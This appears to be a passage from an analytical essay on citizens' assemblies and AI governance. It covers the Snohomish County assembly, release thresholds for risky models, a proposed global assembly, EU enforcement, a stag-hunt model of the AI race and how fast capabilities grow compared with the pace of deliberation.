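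The Snohomish County council passed a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI. It also agreed in advance to respond to the recommendations, as Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports. The non-profit Civic Genius ran the process. FIDE North America advised on the design and was to evaluate the result, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*.

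Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Members received $500 and free childcare for three weekends in May and June 2026, about 40 hours in total. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give the number of members as 40, but KNKX, whose reporter attended, gives 29. The votes support the lower figure, because a proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and never replace a whole department won 79 per cent, which is possible with 29 voters (23 votes) but not with 40. Proposals needed 80 per cent, so it presumably failed by one vote.

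Thirty-five of more than 50 proposals passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions. They also wanted the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer emails and to tell residents whenever they are dealing with a machine. Residents would have legal recourse if their data leaked. A permanent oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees would classify systems by risk and plan audits. One member hoped this would deal with problems that arose after the assembly ended.

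Some members found that the county had already made the decisions they had come to discuss. It was using cameras that read licence plates and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Hillary Moralez complained to KNKX that the county had made many of these choices without consulting residents. Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of the environmental cost of data centres because it was outside the assembly's question. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print these as an appendix.

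The members presented their report to the council on 8 July. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised their work that month. Councilmember Jared Mead, a supporter, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt all the recommendations, but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. New America's announcement of a 2 November discussion of the assembly gave the number of recommendations approved but mentioned no county law based on them.

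### Can lay people handle the subject?

Sceptics object that large parts of the public have been badly wrong about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power, so a random sample of people is likely to be wrong about AI too. Supporters usually reply that assembly members study the subject and question experts before they vote. Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the Belgian panel's oversight committee, told Wetherall-Grujić that a democracy should not treat any subject as too complicated for the public.

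The reply is right about the procedure, and the Snohomish assembly offers some evidence that it works. Al Hleileh, who runs a technology company and spoke to the assembly, told Mehr Demokratie that officials usually ask him about procurement and technical standards. These residents asked good questions that didn't require an engineering degree: whether a system could be wrong about a particular person, what would happen to their data if someone bought the supplier, and who would be accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about a permit.

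People also changed their minds in both directions. Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI, but came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, arrived intending to help the county make the most of AI and left giving more weight to its social effects. In Switzerland, members' views of AI became more favourable on average. These changes don't measure how much anyone learned, and a more favourable view is not necessarily better informed, particularly when an AI research centre does the teaching.

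Mead doubts that most elected officials, himself included, have "even close to an idea" of how government uses AI. If a council of lay people is going to decide anyway, the choice is between people who have studied the question for 40 hours and people who may not have. The Snohomish members could have learned more, since they heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway but from no county employee. The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department.

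The breadth of the question seems to have affected how specific the recommendations were more than the members' expertise did. The Belgians, who were free to discuss anything, told the EU to be open to "a fresh perspective" on the whole economic system. The Swiss asked society to "develop and adopt protective measures" for the world of work. The Snohomish members had a narrower question and wrote rules that a council could vote on, though Rhodes would say that the narrowness had a drawback. Verhulst and Chwalisz criticise global assemblies for producing recommendations too broad to carry out, and that criticism also applies to much of the Belgian and Swiss output.

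### Effects on policy and on democracy

Only the Snohomish members addressed a body that had agreed to answer them and could carry out much of what they asked. Youngs reports that authorities across Europe increasingly take up assemblies' recommendations and no longer treat them as mere public relations. Nearly all major European cities now have some form of deliberative process. Yet dissatisfaction with democracy has persisted or grown, and the far right is gaining support in most of the countries that have held many assemblies. Youngs writes that a sceptic would conclude that the spread of assemblies has had limited political significance.

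This is uncomfortable for Chwalisz, who took up assemblies partly because she thought people turn to populists when they have no real say. The evidence isn't conclusive, because governments may convene assemblies precisely where trust is already falling, and nobody knows how those countries would have voted without them. Assemblies also involve very few people. Sixty Belgians took part in a country of nearly 12 million, and they themselves remarked on how little interest the Belgian media had shown. Youngs's evidence counts against the hope that assemblies in their present form will renew democracy, but it has much less bearing on whether an assembly can write a sensible rule about chatbots for a county.

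### Is a model safe enough to release?

Chwalisz's division of labour works best when the experts can finish their part before the public begins. The Snohomish members came across a case where the experts can't. One group proposed that the county should stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit closer to 5. An auditor can measure the rate, but setting a sensible limit requires both a judgement about values and knowledge of how often employees make the same mistake, whether anyone would notice it and what happens to the resident if nobody does. An error rate of 5 per cent might be tolerable in sorting routine emails but alarming in handling emergency calls.

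Releasing a powerful new model raises the same problem with much more at stake. Suppose testers put the chance of a model helping someone to cause a disaster at about 1 in 1,000, but think it could be as high as 1 in 100. If an assembly had agreed to accept a risk of 1 in 500, the model would pass on the best guess and fail on the pessimistic one, so somebody would still have to decide which estimate should count. That decision is a value judgement, but the need for it emerges only during the technical work. Choices that look technical, such as which dangers to test for and how much testing is enough, also depend partly on whose safety matters most.

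A citizens' assembly would be poorly suited to deciding on each AI model release. Its members need weeks or months, and the evidence may include details of how a model could help someone build a weapon, which should not be shared with 50 people chosen by lottery. Investigating why a system has failed is also a job for specialists who can start the same day.

An assembly could set limits in advance. It could decide which harms count, how much risk to accept for which benefits, whether a company must prove its model safe or a regulator must prove it dangerous, and what officials may do in an emergency without asking anyone. Specialists would apply those limits to each model, and a second assembly could later examine whether the specialists had respected them.

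This still leaves the specialists with a lot of power, since someone has to decide what a phrase such as "acceptable risk" means for a particular model. The second assembly could check their work if they had to publish their estimates, the uncertainty in them and their reasons, except for anything dangerous to reveal. The limits would also need an authority able to stop a release. Snohomish County can decline to use a model, but it cannot keep the model off the market.

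## A global assembly on AI

Most countries are in much the same position as Snohomish County, because the companies that build the leading models are in the United States and China. A global citizens' assembly, with members drawn by lottery from the world's population, would at least match the reach of the technology. But in January 2025 Verhulst and Chwalisz argued against spending heavily on one.

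### The objection of 2025

Verhulst and Chwalisz wrote their paper before the Paris AI Action Summit, where they expected to hear calls for a global assembly on AI. (The paper's web page gives 20 January 2024 as its first publication date. This is evidently a slip for 2025, since in the newsletter version, *AI Localism*, they announce a talk at a summit side event on 11 February 2025.) In the newsletter they presented AI localism as "an alternative vision to a global citizens' assembly", and in the paper they recommended putting the resources into local and regional deliberation instead.

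Verhulst and Chwalisz's main reason is that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level. International bodies can publish principles, such as the OECD's on AI, which around 47 countries support, but they cannot make anyone follow them. Verhulst and Chwalisz also think that global consultations produce advice too broad to use. Their evidence is the global assembly on climate change, which they date to 2022 although it met online in 2021. Its declaration included seven one-sentence statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance" and demanded that all governments and people enforce it. Verhulst and Chwalisz found it hard to point to any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for participants.

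The organisers of the climate assembly might reply that they never relied on an authority that could enforce the proposals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they assumed that institutions would not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure, and that citizens could bring about change with or without institutional support. That is a reasonable aim, but someone would still have to show that pressure followed and that a government or company acted differently because of it.

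Narrower questions could fix the vagueness, which probably comes from asking broad ones, as it did in Belgium and Switzerland. If members were asked whether companies must report dangerous test results to an international body, they would find it hard to answer with a sentence about humanity's best chance. The missing authority is a harder problem, because changing the question will not create one.

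Since then a permanent global assembly has formed. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) reports that the Global Citizens' Assembly first met on 17 January 2026, with 105 members chosen by lottery to represent the world's population. They began with the climate and food crises and were to discuss AI later in the year. The assembly also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Who would have to act on a global assembly's recommendations is therefore a more pressing question than whether to set one up.

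### Could the European Union enforce its decisions?

On its homepage, DemocracyNext summarises its newsletter of 2 October 2026 in one sentence, which lists three ways the EU can enable new democratic institutions: in European countries, through a European Citizens' Assembly as a fourth branch of government, and "by legally enforcing the Global Citizens' Assembly on AI". The summary does not specify what the EU would enforce or against whom.

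EU law could require the Union's institutions to answer every recommendation by a fixed date, as Chwalisz expects of any convener. More ambitiously, it could turn the recommendations into rules for every company that sells AI in Europe, with fines for breaking them. The assembly's recommendations would then be enforceable in a market of about 450 million people, although a company could still release the same model in the United States or China.

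It would also create a problem of legitimacy. If the 105 seats mirrored the world's population, about six would go to people from the EU. Automatic enforcement would let an assembly with 94 per cent of its members from outside the EU make law for EU citizens, bypassing the parliament they elected. Lafont and Urbinati's objection to binding powers would apply especially strongly here. The EU could avoid this by debating and voting on each recommendation like any other proposal, but then the existing institutions would decide and the assembly would be advisory.

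DemocracyNext's European proposals continue an earlier argument, since the 2025 paper favoured a "multi-layered" system with both local and global parts and called for citizens to deliberate on EU policy about AI. The third proposal is at least a change of emphasis, because DemocracyNext had offered localism as an alternative to a global assembly and now wants the law to back one. The two positions may be consistent. If the problem with a global assembly is that nobody will enforce its results, looking for an enforcer is a sensible next step. But the EU could enforce them only within its own market, and it could not enforce recommendations as general as those in the climate declaration, because a court needs a rule specific enough to judge whether someone has broken it.

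### The European Citizens' Assembly

The idea of a fourth branch of government in the October summary goes back to 2023, when Chwalisz, Berg, Nicolaidis and Sintomer proposed a permanent European Citizens' Assembly that would work alongside the existing EU institutions. They called it the EU's "missing branch". DemocracyNext (2023) describes a coalition's plan for a prototype, which would show how citizens could take part at every stage of EU policy by helping to set the agenda, proposing laws, passing them jointly with other institutions and changing the treaties.

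This goes well beyond what the EU does now. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) reports that about 150 citizens from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026, after a panel on democratic resilience that discussed AI among many other topics. Berg and colleagues want more than such occasional advice. They write that political and technocratic elites "must start giving up some control", but they also expect citizens and civil society to organise without waiting for the EU to empower them.

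The Democratic Odyssey, a project that campaigns for a permanent assembly of this kind, has run a trial. According to European Alternatives' *Democracy in Crisis* (2025), 300 citizens met in Athens, Florence, Vienna and online to discuss how Europe could manage crises more democratically. More than 140 people from 27 countries attended the last meeting, according to Democratic Odyssey's *Report from Vienna* (2026). The participants produced a charter with ten "democratic pathways". The European Parliament agreed to host a roundtable in October 2025 on whether a permanent assembly should exist alongside the Parliament, though hosting a roundtable does not give citizens a share in lawmaking.

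The European proposal has a clear advantage over the global one because the EU already makes and enforces law on AI, and the lottery would draw from the people that law binds. Rossi's complaint that no single European electorate exists to grant a mandate still applies, and a European assembly could influence American and Chinese companies only through what they sell in Europe. If the danger is how fast those companies develop models at home, a European rule about sales may come too late.

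### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, think a global assembly could help with that danger even if nobody enforces its decisions. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk agreed too. Landemore and Tang argue that the race between companies will go on regardless, because it is part of a race between countries in which the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use that fear as their main argument against binding rules at home.

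Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang prefer the stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each hunter could leave and catch a hare alone, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

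The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B.

| Illustration only | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is certain that B will slow down, A does better by slowing down too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A is certain that B will race, A does better by racing, because it gets 2 instead of 0. If A is unsure, the choice depends on how much it trusts B to slow down. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will, slowing down is worth 2.4 on average (60 per cent of 4) and racing is worth 2.6 (60 per cent of 3 plus 40 per cent of 2), so A races. At 80 per cent, slowing down is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8, so A slows down. Slowing down becomes the better choice when A puts the chance above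 two thirds. Anything that raises each side's confidence above that level can end the race without a treaty, a fine or a world government.

The argument depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and A should race even if it is certain that B will slow down. Landemore and Tang keep the payoff low because they think a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A government that considers the risk small and the military advantage lasting would disagree, and one such government is enough to prevent cooperation, since its rival cannot safely slow down alone. There is some reason to worry about this. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), governments and companies disagree about the risks of AI, the safeguards it requires and who should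 set them.

### What the assembly would add to inspections

Landemore and Tang think this kind of confidence requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to their systems as employees, which would let the evaluators report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies would hire the evaluators and set the limits they judge against, so rival companies have little reason to trust the arrangement, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

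A global assembly could say how much risk from AI is too much, which inspectors have no special standing to decide. It could also question inspectors in public, which would make it harder for a company or government to bury a bad result. Its members would add nothing to the technical evidence, because they could not inspect a data centre and would know only what the evaluators told them. An international agency with inspectors from many countries, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, might be better suited to gathering that evidence.

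The American and Chinese governments might not find the assembly credible. If seats followed population, China would have about 18 of 105 and the United States four. American officials would notice the difference and ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely about their own government. The organisers could give the two countries equal numbers, but the assembly would then be less representative of humanity, and its credibility is supposed to come from being representative.

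An assembly is also a roundabout way to slow the race between American companies. Congress could require all of them to slow down, so none would have to trust the others to do the same. The proposal makes most sense for the race between countries, where no legislature has power over both sides.

Landemore and Tang published their essay nine days before DemocracyNext's newsletter, but nothing shows that they coordinated. Their author notes list Yale, Oxford and several other institutions, but not DemocracyNext. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for using a lottery in governing AI, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Chwalisz and Tang both wrote for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, though Chwalisz's essay was about the Paris assembly. Landemore and Tang want an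 assembly that belongs to no government, while DemocracyNext wants a group of governments to give an assembly legal force. Such an assembly may be harder to present as neutral in the United States or China the more it depends on the EU for its power.

### Is an assembly too slow?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. By November 2026 public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If that trend continued, the figure would grow a good deal while an assembly worked.

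| Duration | Example of a process this long | Growth in task length | Result, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | EU panel on democratic resilience | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 4 months | French convention on end-of-life law | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
| 8 months | Democratic Odyssey pilot | 4.7 times | 126 hours |
| 12 months | An assembly, with recruitment and an official reply | 10 times | 272 hours |

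Suppose a global assembly spent eight months agreeing that releasing a model able to do 100-hour tasks should require special permission. On this trend, models would pass 100 hours in the seventh month, before members voted. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, much of what members heard from experts at their first session would be out of date by the last. A rule about harms, such as a limit on the acceptable risk of a mass-casualty attack, would go out of date more slowly than one about a particular level of ability.

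DemocracyNext's reply that deliberation may usefully slow decisions down fits Landemore and Tang's purpose, since they want a slowdown. But their plan is circular. The companies and governments will slow down only once they trust one another, and the assembly that is supposed to create that trust needs months in which they have already slowed down. Someone would first have to accept a temporary pause based on inspections alone.

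A permanent assembly would save some of the time. DemocracyNext's *From Projects to Permanence*, published in July 2026, recommends ongoing assemblies for cities and regions, and the same reasoning applies at the global level. The organisers would have to raise the money, set up the lottery and agree on procedures only once. When a new danger appeared, a group that already knew the subject could meet within weeks. Permanence would save less time on deliberation. In Paris, members of a permanent assembly still take nine months to draft a bill. Rotation also brings in new members who have to learn the subject from scratch. Longer terms would mean fewer newcomers, but would give lobbyists more time to get to know the members.

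A standing assembly could also avoid rushed decisions by setting limits for emergencies in advance, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes, and revising them regularly. If it revised them every six months, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow about threefold between revisions, so any limit on ability would need a wide margin. Officials would have to apply the limits between revisions, and no officials yet have the power to do so at the global level.
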